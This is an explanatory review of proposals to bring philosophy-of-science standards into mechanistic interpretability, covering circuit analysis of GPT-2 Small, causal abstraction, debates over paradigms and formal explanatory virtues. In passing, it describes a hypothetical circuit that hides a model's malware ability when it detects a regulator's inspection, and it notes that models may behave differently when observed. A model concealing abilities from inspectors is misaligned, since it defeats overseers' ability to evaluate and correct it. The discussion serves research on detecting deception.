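# Philosophy-of-science standards for interpretability research: the proposals and researchers' responses

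## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what would it mean for it to explain a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal parts and their causal roles in producing its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure but don't design the computation inside it. Training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as tighter control.

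That definition ties understanding to results, but it is less clear whether such understanding also amounts to explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, a series of position papers argued that researchers say they have explained a behaviour, found its cause or located what a network represents without stating what would justify the claim. The papers proposed standards taken from philosophy of science, causal inference and statistics. Many of the disputed issues already appear in one small, heavily studied case.

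### The Mary and John circuit

GPT-2 Small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification.

Each token position has its own list of numbers, which twelve layers update in turn. Every layer contains twelve attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and a block called an MLP, which transforms each position's list separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which change with every input while the weights stay the same. At the end, the model turns the last position's activations into a score, called a logit, for each possible next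 token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads that make up the model's circuit for this task. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and subtracted the other name's logit from the correct name's. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

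Wang and colleagues first used ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but that gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's usual output as a kind of constant. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names ("When Alice and Ben went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"). The average keeps the grammar of the original sentence but loses which names occurred and the fact that one of them occurred twice.

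Activation patching is more selective and replaces activations from one run with those from another. Wang and colleagues devised a variant, path patching, that makes the swap only along chosen routes from a head to later components. They ran the model on a Mary-and-John sentence, gave one head the activations it had on the matching three-name sentence, and recorded how much the logit difference fell. A large fall indicates that the head was sending information needed for the task along that route.

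Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Patching three heads late in the network cut the logit difference sharply. These "name mover" heads attend mostly to the correct name (with an average weight of 0.59) and copy whatever name they attend to. When tested on isolated names, they put the input name among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then patched the routes into the name movers and found four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". One step further back, they found heads that respond to the second "John" and pass on the position of the first.

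They concluded that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, together find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. One class works against the correct answer, possibly as a hedge against serious mistakes.

The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when the outputs of the heads outside it were replaced with averages. Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness, but their own results show that faithfulness alone establishes little. A smaller circuit came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 against 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, yet it failed under further ablations that left the full model working. They therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the model to keep matching when the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a class at a time. But when they searched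 for the heads whose removal caused the largest mismatch, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Redundancy is part of the trouble. When the team knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The study also did not analyze the MLPs, although removing all of them after the first layer destroys the model's performance.

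The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence that repeated "John", the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. But unlike the 87%, this evidence comes from sentences outside the set they used to build the explanation.

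### Features, probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A list of heads does not describe the signals that pass between them. Wang and colleagues separated two signals, one carrying the repeated name and one carrying its position, and found that position mattered more. Many researchers would call such a signal a feature. The word can mean either an internal element, such as a direction in activation space, or the property that the element represents, in this case "the repeated name came second". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow philosophers' terms and call the element the vehicle and the property the content.

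One way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Given the activations at the last word of many sentences, a probe might learn to predict which of the two names was repeated. Its success would show that the information is present, but the network might never use it. Steering tests for use more directly by adding a chosen direction to the activations to shift behaviour. If adding the direction for "the first name was repeated" made the model answer "John" instead of "Mary", that would be evidence that the direction affects the answer, at least when researchers add it artificially.

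Both methods need a guess about what to look for. Single neurons and attention heads are poor guides because many of them respond to several unrelated things. To try to get around this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller model that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all of the f's are zero for any one input. They then inspect the inputs on which a given dictionary element is active and try to name what those inputs have in common. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that this method shares an old weakness of probing, because only correlation supports the label until someone tests it by intervening on the network.

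The Mary and John task has remained a testing ground for these newer tools. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to it and reports that GPT-2 Small gets 79.7% of its prompts right. The difference from Wang and colleagues' 99.3% presumably comes from different prompts or a different scoring rule. Either way, the name covers more than one version of the task, and what a circuit explains depends on the version.

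### Parts, activities and causes

Philosophers of science had a theory of this kind of explanation before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce the same kind of change, from a starting condition to an end condition. Its examples come from biology. In one, a neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and so change the electrical state of the next cell. The molecules and receptors are entities, and diffusing and binding are activities. Describing this process explains how one neuron signals to another. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen give a similar definition, in which parts, their operations and their organisation are jointly responsible for a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's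 *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) quotes their definition alongside several rivals.

The rule "output the name that occurs only once" predicts GPT-2 Small's answers very well, but Carl Craver and David Kaplan would call it a phenomenal model, because it relates inputs to outputs and leaves out the causal structure between them. The circuit description goes further by identifying parts and what each one does. For Machamer and colleagues, each arrow in a mechanism A→B→C stands for an activity, and an arrow that nobody can spell out is a gap in the explanation. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the heads that suppress "John" attend where they do, or what the MLPs contribute. By this standard they have a partial mechanism, which is roughly what they claimed.

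It is less obvious that a network contains entities in the required sense. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, which applies the same theory to deep networks, treats neurons as mathematical abstractions of the hardware that runs them and sets the question aside. A direction in activation space resembles a receptor on a cell even less than a neuron does. Defenders can answer that the theory does not require parts to sit in one place, since the encyclopedia's entry explicitly allows a mechanism's components to be distributed.

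A mechanism is made of causes, so an account of mechanisms also needs an account of causation. On philosopher James Woodward's interventionist view, X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading goes along with storms because air pressure affects both. If a random device sets the dial instead, the connection with storms disappears, so the reading does not cause the storm. A suitable intervention must also be "surgical", meaning that it changes Y only through X. A drug trial without a placebo fails this condition if the act of handing over the pill helps patients recover.

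Ablation and patching are interventions in this sense, and they can fail in the same way. Setting a head's output to zero removes the information it was sending about the names, but it may also disrupt later components that depended on its usual output, so either effect could cause a drop in performance. Replacing the output with its average over three-name sentences is meant to remove the information about the names with less of this disruption.

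The name movers are a harder case. When researchers patch these heads' direct route to the output and hold the other heads fixed, the logit difference falls sharply. When they ablate the same heads and let the rest of the network respond, it falls by 5%. On Woodward's account, the name movers count as causes if one intervention on them changes the output. But how much they matter depends on what the experimenter holds fixed, so a paper that reports only one of the two results misleads its readers. Machamer would instead emphasize what the parts actually do in the undisturbed run. Woodward objects that a list of activities does not tell us which of them are relevant to the result.

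Causal abstraction turns the interventionist idea into a formal test of a whole explanation. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat the network as a detailed causal model and the proposed explanation as a simpler one, and ask whether the simple model is faithful to the detailed one. Suppose the simple model has a variable R, for whether the first or the second name was repeated, and outputs the other name. The researcher first specifies which activations correspond to R. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, which means running the network on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and inserting those activations into the run on the original sentence. In the simple model, the same change to R switches the answer from "Mary" to "John". If the network's answer also switches, the two models agree on that case. The simple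 model is a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on its variables always have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that real explanations of large networks meet this condition only approximately. Geiger and colleagues describe patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering in the same terms.

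### Biology as a model, and a word with four meanings

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, draw the most explicit link between the field and the philosophy of mechanisms. They criticise the habit in explainable AI research of building a separate tool for each question, such as which inputs mattered for one decision. They argue that no number of these answers shows how the system works as a whole, and that safety depends on knowing this because nobody can test every input in advance. They recommend that researchers study a complex network as biologists study an organism, by splitting a capacity into sub-functions (decomposition), assigning those to parts (localisation) and then rebuilding the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

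Kästner and Crook's main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team found neurons that respond to curves and traced their inputs back through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. They used synthetic images to test whether the neurons were instead detecting particular curved objects, and the neurons still responded to curves whatever the colour or fill. One of the team also set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the proposed algorithm, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. It seems stronger than anything in the Mary and John study, where nobody rebuilt the circuit from scratch. Kästner and Crook present the curve detector work as a proof of principle, but it covers one function in the early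 layers of one network, and their case for mechanistic interpretability rests on understanding whole systems.

They also answer the objection that networks may not divide into components with distinct roles. They argue that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that only serious attempts to decompose networks will show how far it extends. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small suggest that the answer will be untidy, because the parts have roles that change when researchers remove a neighbouring part.

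Kästner and Crook use "mechanistic" in the philosophers' sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the field itself uses it in four:

- research that uncovers causal mechanisms between a network's input and output (the narrow technical sense);
- any research that describes a network's internals (the broad technical sense);
- research by a particular community, which grew up around AI safety and largely outside academic venues (the narrow cultural sense);
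- all research on interpreting AI models, language models above all (the broad cultural sense).

The term's history explains why its meaning drifted. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of circuits in image models, to distinguish it from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. When the people around that work turned to language models, an established group of researchers had already been probing those networks and intervening on their neurons for years. The newcomers often did not cite this earlier work, and the older group complained that they were reinventing it. Then, as the new label attracted funding and students, many of the older group adopted it.

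What counts as mechanistic evidence depends on which definition is used. A probe that detects the repeated name in GPT-2 Small's activations meets only the broad technical definition, while Wang and colleagues' patching experiments also meet the narrow one. Some researchers want a still stricter definition that requires an explanation to trace a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that this would exclude most of the field's early work.

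### The proposals in order of date

- **May 2024:** *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* presents causal abstraction as a common framework for methods that intervene on networks.
- **October 2024:** Kästner and Crook urge AI researchers to adopt the discovery strategies of the life sciences.
- **October 2024:** Saphra and Wiegreffe separate the causal meaning of "mechanistic" from the looser ones.
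- **January 2025:** Sharkey and colleagues list the field's open problems, weak theoretical foundations among them.
- **June 2025:** Williams and colleagues call for philosophers as continuing partners in the research.
- **2025 and 2026:** further position papers propose explanatory virtues, stated identification assumptions and comparisons with networks that have random weights.

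## Why would interpretability researchers need philosophers?

Kästner and Crook offered interpretability researchers a strategy that philosophers had identified in the life sciences. Williams and colleagues want a lasting collaboration in which philosophers help the field clarify its concepts, refine its methods and decide what to do about its findings. Others have proposed the same for physics, economics and cognitive science. Because the proposal is easy to agree with but hard to act on, the case for it has to rest on particular problems where philosophers would help.

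The paper first appeared in June 2025 and was last revised in November 2026. In the revision, Williams and colleagues thank three referees and an area chair at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and mention that a position-paper track is hosting their paper. This suggests the paper is in the NeurIPS track for arguments about what researchers should do. The central claim did not change, but the revision adds evidence from work after June 2025, including Anthropic's experiments on introspection in language models and a 2026 workshop on philosophy and machine learning at ICML, another major conference.

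Williams and colleagues discuss three open problems from the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which are how to divide a network into parts, what its features are, and how to detect deception from its activations. They argue that experiments on each problem already depend on the answer to a philosophical question. Researchers who search for the right division of a network assume that there is exactly one. Researchers who announce a new feature may mean the thing in the network that represents (the vehicle) or what it represents (the content). Anyone who builds a lie detector for language models needs to know what separates a lie from a mistake, a joke or a line of fiction, and whether a model has the beliefs and intentions that lying normally requires.

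Experiments also can't determine whether a model's concealment is harmful. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information the model has. One detects signs of a regulator's inspection and hides the model's ability to produce malware. Another suppresses the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and trouble breathing, and directs them to emergency care instead. A detector for concealed information might flag all three, but developers should remove only the malware circuit. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need ethical theory to tell harmful concealment from benign concealment. Most engineers would sort these circuits correctly without help, though, so philosophers would be more useful where people disagree, such as over whether a model should soften bad news for a frightened user.

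### Behaviour and mechanism

The paper's argument about behaviour is probably its most useful part for working researchers. Williams and colleagues share with Machamer and colleagues a definition on which a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. In a language model, the phenomenon is usually something the model does, so researchers have to establish what that is before they can look for the parts responsible. Williams and colleagues therefore think it is misleading at best to contrast mechanistic interpretability, as the study of a network's insides, with research that only compares inputs with outputs. People often draw this contrast because many different algorithms can produce the same answers, so a model's success on a task does not reveal how it succeeds.

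Behaviour also narrows down the candidate mechanisms. Williams and colleagues want experiments that go beyond benchmark scores and map where a model fails, what its failures have in common, and whether it makes the errors that one algorithm would produce and another would not. A model that adds two-digit numbers correctly, for example, might have memorised the sums, or it might add column by column and carry. Testing it on longer numbers would distinguish the two, and errors that cluster where a carry is needed would suggest that the model works in columns. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they repeated both names in the Mary and John sentences.

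Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, start from the same idea and go much further. Both arguments draw on a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who complained that new tools for recording and manipulating neurons had drawn attention away from animals' behaviour. One of their examples is the weakly electric fish, which locates objects in the dark through distortions in an electric field it generates. Researchers had mapped one of its responses by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey disturb only a small patch of the field. They then applied small, local signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

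Friedman and Duede criticize a common way of deciding whether a language model has beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers find an internal state, check it against a list of features that beliefs have, and call it a belief if it matches. Friedman and Duede consider this method too fragile because the same evidence often fits a different state equally well. Their best example is acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Acceptances guide action and are consistent with one another much as beliefs are, so a probe that separates true sentences from false ones cannot show which of the two it has detected. But beliefs follow the evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake. To tell them apart,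 a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the system does.

Friedman and Duede make a similar complaint about intentions, against separate work by Iwan Williams, the philosophy paper's first author. Williams doubted that the features involved in planning the last word of a rhyming couplet count as intentions, partly because a rhyme word that the model does not choose still influences the line. Friedman and Duede answer that people also keep a Plan B open while they carry out Plan A.

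Friedman and Duede's alternative is "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis", which means testing what a model does while systematically changing its circumstances. They propose varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much earlier conversation it can draw on. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models for an opinion, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, the experimenters asked again and found that both the opinions and the choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede stress that this result matters for safe deployment whether or not the models believe anything.

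The acceptance example is a fair criticism of many probing experiments, but it is less clear that it counts against internal methods in general. A researcher could train a probe in one setting and test it in others where the stakes are higher. Friedman and Duede anticipate this proposal and object that designing the dataset would be a research task in itself, but the same is true of most good experiments. Their argument also does not apply to the Mary and John circuit, because Wang and colleagues attributed no beliefs to GPT-2 Small.

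Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural testing has its own weaknesses. A result from one context may not hold in another, models' descriptions of what they are doing are often misleading, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. Safety researchers most want to look inside models in these situations. Friedman and Duede do not oppose such mechanistic work, but say it is only part of understanding a model, and not the largest part. The more modest view of Williams and colleagues seems safer. They hold that behaviour helps researchers decide what to look for and catch bad hypotheses, but that researchers still need internal evidence to choose between mechanisms that produce similar behaviour.

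### The objections

Williams and colleagues answer six objections to their proposal, including that armchair theorising achieves nothing. They accept this as a fair worry about philosophers who argue from first principles, but reply that many philosophers of science now work closely with experiments. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, for example, tested existing probes and found that they generalised badly, while Jacqueline Harding turned theories of representation into criteria that an experimenter can apply. The reply works, but it supports only the narrower claim that the field needs philosophers of this sort, and there may not be many of them.

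Sceptics may also say that philosophers don't know enough about interpretability. Williams and colleagues largely agree, and say that philosophers have to learn the technical material too. They add that a growing number of philosophers have training in computer science, neuroscience or cognitive modelling. They give many examples but don't estimate how many philosophers have such training.

Two more objections are that philosophy has no record of helping interpretability and, conversely, that interpretability researchers already use it. Williams and colleagues answer the first mainly with citations. Papers on causal abstraction cite Woodward, David Lewis and other philosophers of causation, and Anthropic's introspection research discusses philosophical work on introspection and consciousness. Citations are weak evidence, because a researcher can cite a philosopher without doing anything differently.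 Causal abstraction is the better example, because its definition depends on a theory of intervention that philosophers helped to build. Williams and colleagues should have relied on an even better example that they mention elsewhere, in which criticism from Levinstein and Herrmann led Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark to put together new datasets.

Their reply to anyone who thinks the collaboration already happens is that such papers are exceptions. They are probably right, but they have not counted the papers. A survey of how often interpretability papers cite philosophy, and what they use it for, would be easy to run and would settle the disagreement.

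The most troublesome objection is that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues grant that scientists can contribute, but argue that doing philosophy well takes training and knowledge of the literature, without which people reinvent old ideas. They add that philosophers see the bigger picture more easily because they don't have to handle the technical implementation. This is in tension with their reply to the armchair objection, where they praise the philosophers who got involved in experiments.

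### A practitioner reads Kuhn

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) is a real test case for this question. It applies the ideas of Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, to interpretability. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher and the lead author of the review of open problems, first gave the argument as a talk at Google DeepMind.

On Kuhn's account, a new field has no agreed theory or body of facts. Its researchers eventually settle on a paradigm, which is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. They then solve puzzles within that paradigm. Results that don't fit accumulate until the field enters a crisis, and in time a new paradigm replaces the old one. Interpretability researchers often call their own field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it doesn't have a paradigm yet.

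Sharkey disagrees, arguing that interpretability inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that models the mind with artificial neural networks. The ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can spread over many neurons come from there, as do the methods. Neuroscientists were already looking for the stimuli that most excite a given neuron in 1959, and they have long disabled parts of the brain by burning or cooling them, much as interpretability researchers ablate attention heads.

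Sharkey sees two waves within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could make a contribution simply by showing that a deep network contained interpretable structure. They had trouble with neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists had also observed in brains since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022, when researchers adopted the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and sparse autoencoders became the main tool.

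Sharkey thinks the second wave is now in crisis. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Larger dictionaries split features into smaller ones without reaching a basic unit, and results on practical tasks are mixed. A 2025 report of negative results from Google DeepMind's interpretability team finally convinced him. He also mentions that, in Kuhn's scheme, scientists in a crisis turn to philosophy, and the run of position papers since 2024 fits that description rather well.

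Sharkey suggests a possible solution, parameter decomposition, which his own team has been developing. It splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components that add up to the original weights. It aims to reproduce the network's behaviour on each input with as few components as possible, and to keep each component simple. A feature would then be whatever property of an input activates one of these components. Sharkey says the methods do not yet scale well enough to prove that this works.

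In the comments, Adam Shai agreed that neuroscience was an unlucky inheritance but doubted that splitting up weights was so different from splitting up activations. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's paragraphs about parameter decomposition and showed that they were just as good a case for what researchers were already doing. Shai also asked what anyone should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm instead of none. Sharkey answered that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, and that he wasn't sure the question was "very action-relevant". He thought more familiarity with neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

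Other readers of *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* disputed its history. One with a background in neuroscience pointed out that many of the field's inherited ideas date from when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, and that nearly every science switches things off to see what happens. Another asked why Sharkey had left out explainable AI and causal discovery, where researchers had already discussed many of the same problems. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a similar grievance among researchers who studied language models before the "mechanistic" label came into use.

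A commenter called TsviBT asked what people should call a field without a remotely satisfactory paradigm, if not "pre-paradigmatic". A year earlier, Daniel Tan had argued in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* (2024) that a paradigm should have good support, apply widely and open up new research, and that the field's leading candidates fall short. One candidate is the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. Tan gave it 3 out of 5 for support and 2 for each of the other two criteria. He complained that "feature" has no independent definition and that researchers usually invoke the hypothesis after finding something that fits it. A mathematical description of circuits in transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and its successors, scored far higher, but Tan thought it too low-level to answer questions such as whether a model has goals.

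Tan and Sharkey disagree less than their titles suggest. Tan counts something as a paradigm only if it is good, whereas Sharkey says researchers can have a paradigm and be unhappy with it. Commenters noticed this, and one of them, Shai, guessed that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" mostly mean that the field has no good paradigm yet.

The objection therefore holds in part. A practitioner used Kuhn to organise a decade of research, and other readers found the weak points without a specialist's help. A philosopher of science could still have improved the discussion by suggesting alternatives to Kuhn. Imre Lakatos, for instance, asked whether researchers keep predicting new facts or only adjust their theories after each failure. This is closer to Shai's question, because it gives researchers a reason to keep using sparse autoencoders or to abandon them. Williams and colleagues are right that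 philosophical training helps, but this episode does not show that the field's progress depends on it.

Jang draws a more hopeful lesson in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*. Jang wants philosophers embedded at the frontier of research to write the history and philosophy of the science as it happens, and cites Sharkey's post as an example of such work. The example is odd, because Sharkey was already at the frontier as an interpretability researcher.

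### What they recommend

The remaining objection is that the proposal is too vague to act on. Williams and colleagues respond with recommendations at three levels:

- Individual interpretability researchers should read more philosophy, attend philosophy workshops and seminars, start interdisciplinary reading groups, and ask philosophers to comment on drafts. Philosophers should learn the technical material, follow the interpretability literature, and write for venues that its researchers read.
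- Research groups and institutions should supervise graduate students jointly across departments, host philosophers in residence at interpretability labs, and send researchers to philosophy departments in return. They should also run summer schools and fellowships for cross-training and support papers that combine experiments with conceptual work. Funders should offer grants that require interdisciplinary teams.
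- The field as a whole should hold philosophy workshops at machine learning conferences and interpretability sessions at philosophy meetings. It should have interdisciplinary journals, degree courses that teach both subjects, and position-paper tracks with editors and reviewers who know philosophy.

Some of this is under way. Besides the ICML workshop, NeurIPS (2026) announced a wider range of expertise among its position-paper reviewers, partly to handle topics that interest only some parts of the field. This is a step towards what Williams and colleagues want, although the wider expertise might not include philosophy.

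The list answers the charge of vagueness, but almost all of it concerns who should meet, teach or fund whom. It does not specify what interpretability papers should contain that they now lack, or how to tell in five years whether the meetings had helped. The philosopher in residence would be the easiest recommendation to evaluate, because a lab could record which experiments it changed on the philosopher's advice and whether the changes affected the results.

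## What makes one explanation of a network better than another?

Two research teams trained the same small network on the same algebra problem and disagreed about how the network solves it. The network receives two reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 pairs, and a network with one hidden layer can learn to answer essentially all of them correctly.

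Mathematicians can assign each reordering a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network does this too. On their account, it looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two in its hidden layer, and gives the highest score to the reordering that matches the product. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. When they removed the part of the hidden activations that carried the main matrix product, the network's error rose from almost zero to well above that of random guessing.

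In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. On their account, each neuron checks whether the answer belongs to a particular set (a coset), such as the reorderings that send 1 to 5. The neuron adds a number for the left input to a number for the right input, and the two cancel exactly when the answer is in the set. The network identifies the answer by combining many of these checks. Stander and colleagues then replaced the network's usual activation function, which turns negative sums into zero, with one that makes them positive. Their account implies that this should make the checks cleaner, and the network's error did fall. They thought most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted their own equally well.

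Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues found small sets of vectors that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. The most commonly learned large family has five such vectors, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. Each of these neurons has both of the properties that the earlier teams reported. The new account also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' data learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another, because the rarer family needs at least 100 neurons for a complete circuit.

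Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not work the way the coset account describes. The effects were in the same direction as before, so passing those tests was weak evidence for the account.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) open *Evaluating Explanations* with this dispute. They argue that without explicit criteria, researchers who face two plausible explanations can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences. Their criteria build on a companion paper about what counts as an explanation.

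### Valid and faithful explanations

In the companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

- **Model-level:** It explains the network itself, and not the software around it that chooses words or calls tools. Reading a chatbot's written reasoning does not meet this condition.
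- **Ontic:** It refers to things that really exist in the network. An explanation of why a pen fell off a desk fails if it relies on the aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** It goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" predicts that a rod will lengthen but leaves out the vibrating atoms that lengthen it.
- **Falsifiable:** It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

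Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that other kinds of interpretability research can still be useful. But if "without gaps" is meant literally, it rules out the Mary and John circuit, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs unexplained. Yet *Evaluating Explanations* gives circuit analysis full marks for being causal-mechanistic.

A valid explanation can still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of the computations it performs on what it has learned to represent. They call this the "ur-explanation", and they call a researcher's account explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. An account is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the activations it predicts are close to the network's real activations at every layer. Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness compares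 only outputs, so it could not distinguish the matrix account from the coset account if both predicted the right answers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that a network has only one ur-explanation. They base this on Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They apply it both to networks, which predict new data well, and to researchers' accounts of networks, which may predict activations well. The argument gives some reason to think that a successful account is close to the truth, but it does not show that there is only one such account, because two different descriptions could predict the same activations.

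A complete record of every calculation in the network satisfies all four conditions and matches the activations perfectly, but nobody would learn much from it. A good explanation also has to compress that record into something a person can follow, and this might not always be possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about "alien concepts", which matter to a network's computation but could never be understood by any human. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts are not a serious obstacle. In the strong version, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, and in the weak version they can understand most of it.

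They offer no argument that either version is true. They also restrict the principle to systems within "some explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define, so nobody can test the principle yet. Still, they accept that a convincing case against the weak version should lead researchers to reconsider the whole project.

### The virtues and their formulas

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, and an explanatory value as any property that researchers prize in practice. They want the two to match, and collect virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

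The Bayesian tradition asks how probable the observations would be if the explanation were true. For an explanation E and observations x, accuracy is

Acc(E) = P(x | E).

Some explanations predict each observation separately, while others also connect them. Co-explanation measures the connection:

CoEx(E) = log [P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)].

Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of 0.5. If it treats them as unrelated, it gives the pair a probability of 0.25, and its co-explanation is log(0.25/0.25) = 0. If it instead gives the pair a probability of 0.4, its co-explanation is log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. A good account of a circuit might have positive co-explanation because it traces two different errors to the same faulty head.

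Other Bayesian virtues concern how narrowly an explanation limits what researchers should expect to see, and how plausible it was given what they already knew. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn against relying on co-explanation alone, because conspiracy theories do very well on it. They can link almost any set of facts, but only through a very complicated story.

Simplicity comes from Thomas Kuhn's list of what scientists look for in a theory, along with accuracy, consistency, scope and fruitfulness. Fruitfulness has the same formula as accuracy, but applies to data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. For simplicity, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three measures:

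- Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation.
- Conciseness is the explanation's length in bits, given what the reader already knows.
- Complexity, in the sense of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation.

The choice of measure can change which explanation ranks higher. An account with three components that take 100 bits each to describe is more parsimonious than one with ten components that take 10 bits each. But the second account is more concise, because it takes 100 bits in total rather than 300.

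The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation should be hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the goddess Demeter's sadness while her daughter was in the underworld. This predicts one winter a year, but any other sad goddess would do just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, and it also accounts for the opposite seasons in Australia. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the idea into a score,

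hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where k is a measure of complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this score, meaning that no small edit improves it. Take an explanation with an accuracy of 0.4 and a complexity of 10 bits. Its score is −1.32 − 10 = −11.32. An extra clause that doubles the accuracy to 0.8 gains one bit, but if the clause takes three bits to state, the score falls to −13.32. If a researcher can delete a two-bit clause without losing any accuracy, though, the original was not hard to vary.

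The formula doesn't quite capture Deutsch's idea. Replacing Demeter with a goddess whose name is equally long leaves the score unchanged, so the swap counts against the myth only if a local maximum must score strictly higher than its neighbours. The score also already combines accuracy and simplicity, so giving hard-to-vary explanations separate credit partly counts those virtues twice.

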